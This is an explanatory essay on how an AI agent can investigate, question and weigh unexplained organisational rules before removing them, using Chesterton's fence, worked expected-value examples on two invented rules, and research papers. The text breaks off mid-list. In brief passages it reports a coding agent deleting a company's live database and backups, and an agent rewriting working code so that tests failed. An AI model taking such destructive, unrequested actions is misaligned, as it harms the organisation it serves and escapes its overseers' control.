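# What an AI agent should do before changing a rule it does not understand

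## The problem: a rule with no visible reason

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps on its own, for example by reading files, running programs, sending messages and changing settings. Some agents can change how an organisation works. When someone tells such an agent to speed up a procedure, it will come across steps that slow the work down for no reason it can see. A payment might wait a day, an order might need two signatures where one would seem enough, or a piece of code might check for a condition that never appears to occur, with no comment explaining why.

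Here, a rule is any standing instruction, check, approval step or prohibition that constrains how people or programs work, whether it is in a handbook or in software. Its rationale is the reason someone made it, as far as records or memory preserve that reason. An agent can usually see the rule and the burden it imposes, but the rationale may be in an old email, only someone who has left may remember it, or it may be lost. People had this problem long before AI agents existed, and the best-known advice on it comes from an English essayist writing about family life.

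### Chesterton's fence

G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929) collects essays he wrote for Catholic publications, according to The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57-The Thing*. One of them, "The Drift from Domesticity", defends the household against its critics and opens with a fence or gate across a road. A reformer sees no use in the fence and proposes to clear it away. Another, whom Chesterton considers more intelligent, answers, "I certainly won't let you clear it away." He tells the first reformer to go away and think, and may let him destroy the fence once he can come back and say what it is for.

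Chesterton argues that someone built the fence, probably in their right mind, and had some reason to think it would do somebody good. Until we know that reason, we cannot judge whether it was sound. If something built by people like ourselves looks entirely meaningless, we have probably missed something about it. A reformer can avoid this conclusion by supposing that all his ancestors were fools, but Chesterton replies that he would then probably have inherited their folly.

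The argument shows only that the fence probably once had a reason, which is less than its admirers sometimes take from it. The reason may have been bad, the fence may never have done what its builder hoped, or the danger may have passed. Concluding that the fence should stay because somebody had a reason for it is an appeal to tradition, the fallacy of treating a practice as right because it is old. Chesterton does not make this mistake. He says an inquiry into a fence's history might show that its purposes were bad, that they have since become bad, or that the fence no longer serves them. Any of these would be grounds for pulling it down. His examples of people entitled to break a convention are people who understood it. Joan of Arc knew why women wore skirts, and he thought this made her more justified in not wearing one.

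The version that most people know omits much of this. Muehlenberg (2022), in *On Chesterton's Fence*, quotes the passage from the printed book and contrasts it with the popular saying that one should never take a fence down before knowing why it was put up. John F. Kennedy apparently liked the saying and credited it to Chesterton, though the wording is probably not Chesterton's. The saying keeps the prohibition but leaves the reader to infer that one may remove the fence after learning its purpose. Farnam Street's *Chesterton's Fence*, a popular explanation of the principle, adds that not every fence should remain standing and that the original reason may have been a poor one.

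Two details of the parable matter more for an agent than they did for Chesterton's readers. First, a reformer who understands the fence's purpose "may" be allowed to remove it, so permission is still a separate decision. Second, someone other than the reformer makes that decision. An agent with permission to edit a company's procedures can propose removing a rule, judge its own explanation of the rule, and remove it without anyone else's approval.

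Chesterton also doesn't say how long the reformer he sends away should think, or what should happen if the reason is lost for good. Taken literally, the passage would keep such a fence up for ever, and an organisation that followed it would slowly pile up rules that nobody could explain.

### Two kinds of error

An agent that faces an unexplained rule can remove it while it is still preventing harm (wrong removal) or keep it when it no longer does anything useful (needless retention).

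Tulkens (2026), in *From Chesterton's fence to Chesterton's gap*, calls it a rite of passage for programmers to rewrite code that looks foolish, break the live system, and only then discover why the code was written that way. Tulkens also acknowledges that sometimes the rewrite is better, and the old code had been burdening everyone for no benefit.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a clear example of a rule kept after it was no longer needed. One of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold at once. Engineers corrected for this in the harness, the software that runs the model and passes its actions on to other programs, by adding a step that periodically reset the model's working text. When they ran the same harness with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the fault had gone and the resets had become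 "dead weight". The engineers could see this because they knew what the resets were for. A newcomer who didn't know the reason couldn't have told from the step itself whether removing it would bring back an old failure. Knowing a rule's purpose therefore protects against both removing a rule that is still needed and keeping one that isn't, and this is a better argument for Chesterton's advice than reverence for ancestors.

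Wrongly removing a rule tends to cause an incident with a known date and cost. Keeping a needless rule wastes a little effort every working day, but this is seldom recorded, so an agent whose principals complained only about incidents would drift towards keeping every rule. Anthropic warns against this in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, writing that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that excessive caution is a risk just as real as harm.

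Two roles determine whose loss counts and who has the authority to accept it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Anthropic uses the word in much the same way, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The rule owner is the person responsible for the rule, and is often not the principal. For example, a head of purchasing may ask an agent to shorten the paperwork for suppliers when the slowest step belongs to somebody in finance. The head of purchasing can sincerely tell the agent to go ahead without knowing what that step protects.

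### How an agent differs from a new employee

Newcomers to any workplace meet unexplained rules. Roblog's *Chesterton's many fences* applies the parable to new hires and new teams, on the ground that a group's habits form in response to specific problems that later arrivals did not see. Anthropic also compares its models to new employees. In its example, an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, even when a customer asks. A new employee would probably guess that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply. Anthropic wants Claude to give such instructions the same benefit of the doubt, even when it cannot think of the reason, but to give less of it the more harmful the instruction could be.

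Giving a rule the benefit of the doubt works when the agent only has to follow it. An agent told to streamline is in a harder position, because it has two instructions from the same organisation, the standing rule and the request to cut steps, and it can't give both the benefit of the doubt. The comparison with an employee also fails in other ways.

Memory is one of them. An employee who removed the wrong check last spring will remember it this spring. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that long-running agents work in separate sessions, and that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge of the shift before. Developers can give an agent a place to store notes. Anthropic's own platform has a memory tool with which Claude writes files for later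 sessions, and it keeps a log of everything that happened in a session. But the agent then remembers only what it or its developers arranged to save. Even within one long task, software may condense or discard earlier text to make room, and Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to know which parts later steps will need. An agent could therefore lose a rule owner's explanation within hours and still be able to delete the rule.

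Employees also learn a lot that nobody writes down. Colleagues mention the supplier who once caused trouble or the auditor who insisted on a form, and they wince when someone proposes dropping a step. An agent works from the documents and systems it can open. If the reason for a rule has only been passed on in conversation, even a thorough search won't find it. Finding no reason is therefore weaker evidence that the rule is pointless than it would be if organisations wrote everything down.

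An AI agent can also change a rule before anyone has time to object. A person who wants to abolish an approval step normally has to draft a proposal and discuss it in meetings, which gives others a chance to respond. Tulkens observes that the cost of producing code has fallen to almost nothing, and that contributors now send software projects changes of 10,000 lines without first asking whether anybody wants them. His complaint is about unwanted additions, but deletion takes no more effort. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent destroyed a rental software company's live data and its backups in nine seconds. An agent that can change one rule can generally change fifty in an afternoon, and many copies of the same model may be doing similar work elsewhere with the same habits. Anthropic notes that because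 so many people send Claude similar messages, its responses are more like policies than individual choices. The same holds for how an agent treats unexplained rules. A mistaken habit leads to repeated mistakes, so it makes sense to judge the habit by its average result over all the rules it touches.

### Two invented rules

The two rules below make it possible to compare such habits in figures. Both are invented, and so are all their numbers.

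The payment rule delays every change to a supplier's bank details by 24 hours. If the rule is needed, it prevents fraud, such as someone posing as a supplier and asking for future payments to go to a new account. The stationery rule requires a second signature on orders for office supplies. If that rule is needed, it prevents mistaken orders.

| | Payment rule | Stationery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000 changes of bank details | 1,000 orders |
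| Cost of the rule in each case | $20 of delay | $1 |
| Cost of the rule a year | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Harm it stops a year, if needed | 0.5 frauds of $150,000 each | 50 mistaken orders of $40 each |
| Value of that harm a year | $75,000 | $2,000 |
| Agent's initial probability that the rule is needed | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Here, a "needed" rule stops harm at the stated rate now and has done so for ten years, while any other rule has never stopped any. This leaves out rules that were once useful but no longer are, such as Anthropic's resets. Such rules are common, but including them would complicate every calculation. The definition also lets old records count as evidence about whether a rule is needed now. The probability of 0.3 is the agent's estimate before it investigates. It is compatible with Chesterton's claim that somebody surely had a reason for the rule, since people also make rules against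 dangers that never arrive.

Suppose that the agent removes the rule at once and for good. The organisation saves the yearly cost of the rule for certain, and with probability 0.3 it suffers the harm that the rule was stopping. Measured against leaving the rule in place, the expected value of removal, meaning the average result over many such cases, is

expected value = yearly saving − (probability that the rule is needed × yearly harm if needed)

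For the payment rule this gives $20,000 − (0.3 × $75,000) = $20,000 − $22,500 = **−$2,500 a year**.

For the stationery rule it gives $1,000 − (0.3 × $2,000) = $1,000 − $600 = **+$400 a year**.

Removing the rule immediately is a mistake in the first case and an improvement in the second, even though the agent is equally ignorant and the probability is the same in both. An agent that took Chesterton's principle as a flat prohibition would keep both rules until somebody explained them, and would lose $400 a year by keeping the second.

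If an agent deletes the payment rule, there is a 70% chance that the rule was useless and the organisation gains $20,000 a year. There is a 30% chance that the rule was needed, in which case the organisation saves the $20,000 but loses $75,000 to fraud, a net loss of $55,000 a year. An agent that deleted rules of this kind on sight would be right most of the time but would still lose money overall, an average of $250,000 a year for every hundred deletions. Deleting the stationery rule would lead to either a gain of $1,000 or a net loss of $1,000, and the gain is more likely.

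The payment result is also close. Removal breaks even when the probability that the rule is needed equals the yearly saving divided by the yearly harm, which is about 0.27 for the payment rule and 0.5 for the stationery rule. If the agent's estimate for the payment rule fell from 0.3 to 0.25, the calculation would favor removal by $1,250 a year. No one could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other after a first glance at the procedure, whereas the stationery decision would stay the same even if its estimate were off by a fairly large amount.

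These sums treat a dollar lost to fraud the same as a dollar saved in delay, which is wrong for a small firm that could not survive a single loss of $150,000. They also assume that the agent knows how much harm each rule would prevent, which it would not know at work. An agent that doesn't know why bank details wait a day has to estimate the size of the harm as well as its probability. If it doesn't think of fraud and assumes that the wait exists to catch typing errors, it will estimate the harm to be as small as for the stationery rule and confidently delete the payment rule.

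Removing the rule immediately and keeping it permanently are only the two crudest policies. An agent can first look for the rule's possible purpose in the records it can reach, which takes up nobody else's time. If the records do not explain the rule, it can ask the people responsible. When it does make a change, it can choose one that it can undo. If doubt remains, it can remove the rule on trial, for a limited period or a share of cases, and watch what happens. If the purpose is still unknown after all this, or if a trial would be too dangerous, it can keep the rule.

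## Working out what the rule might be for

Chesterton told his reformer to go away and think, but he didn't say how. An agent that can read an organisation's records can also look there for evidence of a rule's purpose, because most purposes imply something about the past. If a rule exists to stop fraud, somebody was probably worried about fraud when the rule was introduced.

### Investigating a rule in five steps

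1. Find when the rule first appeared, who introduced it, and what happened shortly before.
2. List the failures that the rule could prevent, including unlikely ones.
3. For each possible purpose, write down something that the records should contain if it is the true one and probably wouldn't contain otherwise.
4. Check the records for each of these signs.
5. State which purposes survive and what remains unexplained.

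The agent should propose purposes for the rule that are specific enough for a record to show them wrong. "Better control" fits any record, so no record can be evidence for or against it.

Suppose the records show that the payment rule's 24-hour delay first appeared in the settings of the company's payment software eleven years ago, and that the employee who entered it has since left. In the month before it appeared, the company had changed banks and hired a new finance manager. Either event could have prompted the rule for several reasons.

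| Possible purpose | What the records should show | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: the real supplier, or a suspicious clerk, has a day to object to an impostor's request | A notice to the supplier's existing contact, and some changes cancelled after an objection | The software can send such a notice, but somebody has switched it off. The log of cancelled changes covers 90 days and contains no objections |
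| Typing errors: staff have a day to correct a mistyped account number | Corrections during the wait | Four corrections in 90 days, all to numbers that the bank would have rejected anyway |
| An old nightly transfer: the bank once accepted changes only once a day | Changes that take effect at the same hour every night, and the same wait for new addresses | Every wait lasts exactly 24 hours and applies only to bank details |

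The agent can rule out the nightly transfer as the reason for the rule. Someone may have created the rule to catch typing errors, but the bank's own checks now deal with those. Concern about fraud would explain why the delay covers only bank details, although a company worried about fraud would be unlikely to have turned off the notice. The agent should report all of this, including that it doesn't know who turned off the notice or why.

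The empty log looks like evidence against fraud, but it is weak evidence. A needed payment rule stops one fraud every two years on average, or about 0.12 in 90 days. Even if every stopped fraud left an entry, a needed rule would produce an empty 90-day log about 88% of the time, and an unneeded rule would always produce one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the rule is needed becomes

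(0.3 × 0.884) ÷ (0.3 × 0.884 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ **0.275**

At that probability, removing the rule would still cost about $600 a year on average. If the log went back ten years, a needed rule would have stopped about five frauds, and an empty log would bring the probability that the rule is needed below 0.01. But the log covers only 90 days and the other findings are mixed, so the agent has little reason to abandon its rough estimate of 0.3.

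The stationery rule is easier to investigate. If it is needed, it stops about twelve mistaken orders in 90 days, so a complete log with no refused orders would mean the rule is almost certainly unneeded. If nobody logs refusals, the agent's estimate stays at 0.3 here too. Recent records are therefore much more informative about frequent small harms than about rare large ones, where wrongly removing a rule does the most harm. Even when records show that a rule stopped something, the agent usually needs a trial to find out whether another check would have stopped it anyway.

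### What a rule's survival reveals

The fact that a rule has lasted is also evidence. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives there. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to say that it should not break the vase in its path. A robot that followed only the stated goal would walk through the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. Someone who didn't care about vases might well have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that Alice does care.

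The formal version describes each state of the world by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether anyone is standing on a carpet. Alice's preferences are a set of weights on these features, written θ, and the robot has to estimate them from the single state s₀ that it finds on arrival. For any candidate θ, it considers every sequence of actions by which Alice could have brought about that state and adds up their probabilities:

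p(s₀ | θ) = sum, over all possible pasts that end in s₀, of p(past | θ)

The calculation assumes that Alice nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. The robot then looks for the θ that makes the observed state most likely. This tells it little about whether Alice likes walking on carpets, because the room would look much the same either way.

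A simplified calculation shows why time matters. Suppose someone indifferent to the vase would break it on half of all trips across the room, someone who cared never would, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. If the vase is still intact after one trip, the odds are 2 to 1 that Alice cares. After five trips, they are 32 to 1. In their own tests, Shah and colleagues found that a robot that assumed too short a past stayed unsure what Alice wanted. One that assumed too long a past could generally still infer what to avoid, but was worse at inferring tasks Alice wanted done.

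In these tests, which used small simulated rooms, the robot added the inferred preferences to its stated goal and walked around the vase. In another room, a toy train needed a fresh battery to keep running, and Alice had already used one of her two. Simpler methods that penalised side effects left the last battery alone and let the train stop, unless the robot's instructions mentioned the train. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences put the battery in. An agent asked to streamline a procedure similarly needs to distinguish changes people would mind from changes they would welcome.

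The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence about her, and the robot broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

Many workplace rules are like the distant vase. Unless somebody had the occasion and the power to remove a rule, its survival isn't evidence that people value it. Staff encounter the stationery rule with every order, so they have had many chances to complain about it. The payment delay is a software setting that perhaps two people know how to change, and it may have lasted because neither of them ever thought about it. The agent can look for occasions when someone did think about it. If an employee re-entered the delay by hand when the company replaced its software, that is much better evidence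 that people value it than if the new program copied the old settings automatically.

Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot already knew how its world worked, including what breaks a vase. The researchers had chosen the features by hand, and the rooms were small enough for a computer to go through every possible state. Only one person, Alice, had shaped the rooms, whereas many people with conflicting aims shape an organisation. So an agent can use the same kind of reasoning about a company, but it could not run the calculation.

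The method also does not settle what to do when inferred preferences conflict with instructions. Preferences inferred from the present state will usually favour keeping things as they are, while a request to streamline requires change. The researchers added the inferred preferences to the instructed ones with an adjustable weight, but suggested that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

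### Purposes that a search for effects will miss

In the second step of the investigation, the agent lists failures that the rule could prevent, but some rules are useful without directly preventing any. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, define a "silly rule" as one that gives nobody else a direct material benefit when a person follows it. They stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

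One example comes from studies of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers, which has no obvious effect on the arrow's flight, and they carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they took 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching might drop the steps that seemed useless. But the others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, longer and with bright feathers, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

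In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built to explain such rules, members of a group meet in random pairs, and in each meeting an outsider decides whether to break one rule. One member of the pair is the potential victim and the other a bystander, who either always punishes violations or never does. Punishers give up a small part of their payoff to show that they are punishers, and the outsider obeys whenever the bystander is one. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the group are punishers. A silly rule does not affect the victim's payoff, but everyone learns a little more about how many punishers there are, and members who conclude that there are too few can leave.

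The researchers simulated groups of 100 members, 1,000 groups for each setting. When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was confident of this, silly rules only lowered members' payoffs, and groups with more of them collapsed more often. The result changed when the share of punishers stayed the same but members were unsure of it. If signalling lowered payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups in which nine out of ten meetings concerned silly rules survived 250 time steps, with around 50 members each on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before their size stabilised. When the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was the better outcome because members no longer benefited from belonging.

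This simulation's result depends on the assumption that people who enforce trivial rules also enforce important ones. But an office manager may chase every missing signature and overlook a fraud. Still, the agent can check whether the second signature on stationery orders might reassure staff that someone is still watching how money is spent. This works only if people notice a missing signature and react, as the Awá did to the odd arrows. If orders regularly go through with one signature and nobody remarks on it, the rule isn't serving this purpose.

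Deterrence is also easy to miss, because a rule that deters every would-be offender leaves no record of offences. In the model, outsiders obey whenever they see a punisher, so nobody ever has to punish anyone.

Suppose the agent did have an empty ten-year log of objections for the payment rule, but the delay deters four out of five fraudsters from trying. Even if the rule is needed, the log would then have only one entry in ten years on average, and it would be empty 37% of the time. The probability that the rule is needed falls from 0.3 to about 0.14, and removal looks worth $9,800 a year. If the delay deters every fraudster, the empty log is no evidence about whether the rule is needed, so the probability stays at 0.3 and removal loses $2,500 a year. The agent can't tell from the log which of these is true, so it would have to look where the rule doesn't apply, such as the years before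 it existed, similar firms without a delay, or payments within the same company that go out immediately.

### Reasons that justify removal or an exception

Sometimes an investigation finds that a rule exists for a bad reason. Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib in December 2022, accepts Chesterton's advice but denies that it is a reason to keep economic regulations. He relies on public choice theory, which applies economic analysis to politics. On his account of the theory, lobbyists obtain most regulations to protect themselves at the public's expense. In his view, critics who have learned this have followed Chesterton's advice and found a reason to remove the regulations.

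Corcoran supports this with the economist Ronald Coase, who recalled that almost all the studies of regulation he published as a journal editor found bad results. He also cites Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution, who makes an exception for environmental protections. Such findings may lower an agent's estimate of the chance that an unexplained economic regulation does any good. But they can't show why someone wrote a particular rule, and they concern government regulation, while the agent deals mostly with an organisation's internal rules. For those, the agent needs evidence about the rule itself. If old emails showed that one manager had demanded the second signature on stationery to gain a veto over a rival's budget, the agent would know the reason and have a good argument for dropping the rule.

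One of Corcoran's readers objected that interest groups can also turn the repeal of rules to their advantage. Corcoran agreed that much so-called deregulation replaces old rules with new ones that favour special interests. An agent should therefore also ask who gains from removing a rule, and the beneficiary may be the principal who requested the removal.

Knowing a rule's purpose can also justify a smaller change than removal, such as an exception. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, draw on contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms each time takes too much effort, so people use rules to approximate them. An AI system that understands rules this way can recognise cases they were not meant for. In one of the paper's examples,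 a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every affected neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party. The ban exists to protect those neighbours, so the party can be an exception, and the ban still applies the next night.

Levine and colleagues tested the approach on 240 invented dilemmas that an AI agent might face. In half of them, following the usual rule gave the wrong answer. Models told to reason from rules did much worse on these cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation between the people affected were almost always right, though they generated the most text. The researchers wrote both the dilemmas and the correct answers, so the test shows that models can follow the method when asked, but it is weaker evidence that real neighbours would agree with the result.

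If the payment rule exists to stop fraud, the agent could propose waiving the delay whenever staff have confirmed a change by calling the supplier on a number already on file. If half of all changes qualified, the company would save $10,000 a year, less the cost of the calls, and the delay would still apply to the other half. If the agent wrongly believed the rule was there to catch typing errors, it would instead propose waiving the delay for account numbers that pass the bank's validity check, which a fraudster's account would also pass because it is a real account.

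### Plausible explanations that are false

A language model asked what a rule is for will almost always give an answer, and a false answer can sound as plausible as a true one. For example, "it catches typing errors" is a sensible reason for the payment delay. An explanation gets very little support from fitting the rule's wording, because the model made up the explanation from that wording.

Before acting on an explanation, the agent should therefore be able to quote a passage that gives or implies the reason for the rule. The passage should come from a record that existed before the investigation began, such as an incident report, an email or a note attached to a software change. The explanation should also have passed a check that competing explanations failed, as when the exact 24-hour wait ruled out the nightly transfer. If either is missing, the explanation is a guess, and the agent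 should treat the rule's purpose as unknown.

If the agent writes down its guess about what a rule is for, it should label it as a guess. A rationale recorded beside a rule helps whoever maintains the rule, but the next agent to read the handbook may mistake an unlabelled guess for an account from someone who was there when the rule was made.

### Old descriptions mistaken for commands

Even a genuine record can mislead an agent if it is out of date. Software projects often contain an instruction file that a coding agent reads before starting work. The file might include the line "Use print() for progress messages" because the programmers did that when they wrote it. If they later switch to another method and forget to update the file, it will still contain a description of their old practice, worded as a command.

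For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently followed another. They then had Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) add a feature to each project. Each feature involved four or five choices between conventions, drawn from 16 kinds. In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file included one extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

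| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but generally followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code.

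Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. The agent software presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that hostile text on a web page can't control them. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment varied only the extra sentence and did not directly test the effect of training.

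The sentence may not suit every unexplained rule, because in all 40 projects the instruction file was the part that was out of date. If the file is right and a careless programmer has ignored it, an agent following the sentence would copy the mistake. This risk is serious for checks and prohibitions, because a gap between rule and practice may be the violation the rule exists to prevent. Telling the agent to report every inconsistency is generally safer than telling it which side to believe.

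Xu and Wu also distinguish rules from descriptions that an agent can check. For example, the agent should follow the rule "Run the tests before you commit", but it can compare the description "We use print for progress messages" with the code. A handbook line saying that new bank details take effect the next day could be a rule to wait or a description of how the old bank worked.

### The US government's deregulation tool

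In 2025 the US government tried using AI to review rules on a large scale. The project came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up to cut spending and regulation. Hannah Natanson and colleagues described it that July in a Washington Post report, which JL reproduced in *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (2025). According to a DOGE presentation, the tool was to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find roughly 100,000 to eliminate. In the presentation, DOGE classed 50% of regulations as not required by law, 38% as required, and 12% as not required but needed by an agency. It claimed that the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. A HUD spokesperson said no decisions were final, and the White House said it had not approved any single plan.

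Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, later obtained the instructions given to HUD staff, as it describes in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. The main test in the guide, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), was whether a statute required each section, yes or no. The guide also lists nine criteria, several of which concern whether a regulation goes beyond what Congress authorised. Others concern whether it burdens small businesses or impedes innovation, and one compares costs to private parties with public benefits, as a "high-level policy consideration". None covers why the regulation was made or what effects it has had since.

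Only the staff who reviewed the tool's recommendations could take a rule's purpose into account. They could keep a section that no statute required if they explained why it was essential to the department's work. But elimination was "the default case", and the guide called for three or four sentences to overrule a proposed deletion and about one sentence to delete something the tool had proposed to keep. This nearly reverses Chesterton's advice, since reviewers had to explain a rule to keep it.

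The yes-or-no test was also legally crude. A separate AI project, described on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, sorts regulations into four groups: those a statute directly mandates, those it authorises but does not mandate, those related to the statute but not clearly mandated or authorised, and those unrelated to it. The second group contains rules that Congress left agencies free to make, and the HUD test would mark them as not required.

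One HUD employee told the Post that the tool made several errors, including a couple of places where it misread correct regulatory wording and reported that it went beyond the statute. This is a single anonymous account and gives no error rate, but it describes confident explanations that proved wrong when someone checked them against the source. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a source familiar with the documents who feared that the model would favour deletion because its users plainly wanted it. The source also said the documents don't make clear whether HUD has rescinded any rule on the tool's advice.

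If no law requires the 24-hour payment delay, the same procedure would recommend deleting it. A reviewer could keep it by explaining in three or four sentences why it was essential, but only if they already knew what it was for.

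## Deciding when to ask, whom to ask and what to ask

When the records don't explain a rule, somebody in the organisation may be able to. Asking takes that person's time and delays the task, so an agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* separates gaps that an agent can fill through its own research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells an assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". Decision theory offers a way to calculate when a question is appropriate.

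### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the expected result is when the agent learns a fact before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea, which dates from the 1960s, to AI agents. For any question,

value of the question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

To estimate how well things would turn out if it asked, the agent works out what it would do after each possible answer and averages the results, weighting each by how likely that answer is. It asks only if the expected improvement over not asking outweighs the burden of asking.

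For the payment rule, the best choice without asking is to keep the 24-hour delay, which counts as zero because all the sums compare a change with leaving the rule in place. Suppose the rule owner knows for certain whether the delay is needed. With probability 0.3 the agent learns that it is and keeps it, gaining nothing. With probability 0.7 it learns that the delay is useless and removes it, saving $20,000 a year. The answer is therefore worth

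(0.3 × $0) + (0.7 × $20,000) − $0 = **$14,000 a year**

If the question costs $100 of staff time, the agent should ask it, because it would be worth $140 even if the person had only a 1% chance of knowing the answer.

For the stationery rule, the agent would remove the second signature without asking, for an expected gain of $400. If it knew the truth, it would remove the rule only in the 70% of cases where that saves money, so the answer is worth

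(0.7 × $1,000) − $400 = **$300 a year**

One $100 question leaves $200 of the first year's $300 benefit, and three questions use it all up. An agent that wrote to two wrong people before reaching whoever approves stationery would have done as well, on average, by removing the rule without asking.

The agent is equally unsure about both rules, but an answer about the payment rule is worth nearly fifty times as much as an answer about the other. This is why Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object to methods that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Such methods ignore what depends on the answer, and may favour a question that is irrelevant to the task.

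Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also count the value of acting first and being corrected afterwards. Suppose the agent removes the stationery rule without asking. If the rule was needed, somebody complains after a month and the agent restores it, at a net cost of about $83. The expected result for the first year is therefore (0.7 × $1,000) − (0.3 × $83), or about $675. Asking first gives $700 minus $100 for the question, or $600, so asking is the worse choice if complaints arrive that quickly. With the payment rule, the first sign of a mistake may be a $150,000 fraud, and restoring the delay would not recover the money.

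The calculation can go badly wrong if the agent overlooks the harm that a rule prevents. If it assumes that the payment delay only catches $2,000 of typing errors a year, removing the delay saves money whatever the answer, so asking is worth nothing. But if it allowed a 3% chance that the delay was preventing $75,000 of fraud a year, an answer would be worth 0.03 × $55,000 = $1,650, because if the delay does prevent that fraud, removing it loses a net $55,000 a year. An agent that leaves some probability for large harms it can't identify will therefore ask about many rules that it would otherwise have deleted. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of how well agents question people, avoids this difficulty by using decisions whose stakes a program can compute exactly, but agents at work have no such program.

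### Choosing by regret

The value of information also depends on the probability that the rule is needed, and the estimate of 0.3 is rough. Another approach uses regret instead of probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded, given how things turned out. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define a choice's maximum regret as its largest regret across all possible cases. The minimax-regret choice is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

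| | Payment rule | Stationery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from keeping the rule if it is useless | $20,000 a year | $1,000 a year |
| Regret from removing the rule if it is needed | $55,000 a year | $1,000 a year |
| Minimax-regret choice | Keep | Tie |

Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it ranks keeping and removing the stationery rule equally, even though the rule is more likely to be useless than needed. Maximin, a more cautious method, picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. It would keep both rules, along with any other rule that might prevent more harm than it costs, however unlikely that was. Minimax regret is less one-sided because it counts the savings missed by keeping a rule as a loss.

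Regan and Boutilier used regret to choose yes-or-no questions about how much a user valued various outcomes. They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown values. The program needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a plan that was provably the best for that user. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the user's values remained, but it made no difference to which plan was best. Always asking about the least certain value left only about 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

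Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, extend this to an agent that might change something its user wants left alone. They describe the world by its features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features ("free") and must not change others ("locked"). It treats the rest, which are unknown, as locked until the user says otherwise. For an agent revising a procedure, each rule would be a feature, and suspending the rule would change that feature.

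In their example, a user asks a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The shortest route crosses a carpet, which the robot would dirty. Other routes involve moving boxes that may contain something fragile, or opening a door. The robot could ask about every object on the floor, but the user would find this tedious, so Zhang and colleagues limit it to one question covering at most *k* features. The robot chooses the question as follows:

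1. It plans as if every unknown feature were free, and notes which unknown features the best plan would change. Here, that is the carpet.
2. It treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which brings in a box and a door. It repeats this with different combinations of locked features until no new ones appear.
3. From the features it has found, it takes a possible question about *k* of them.
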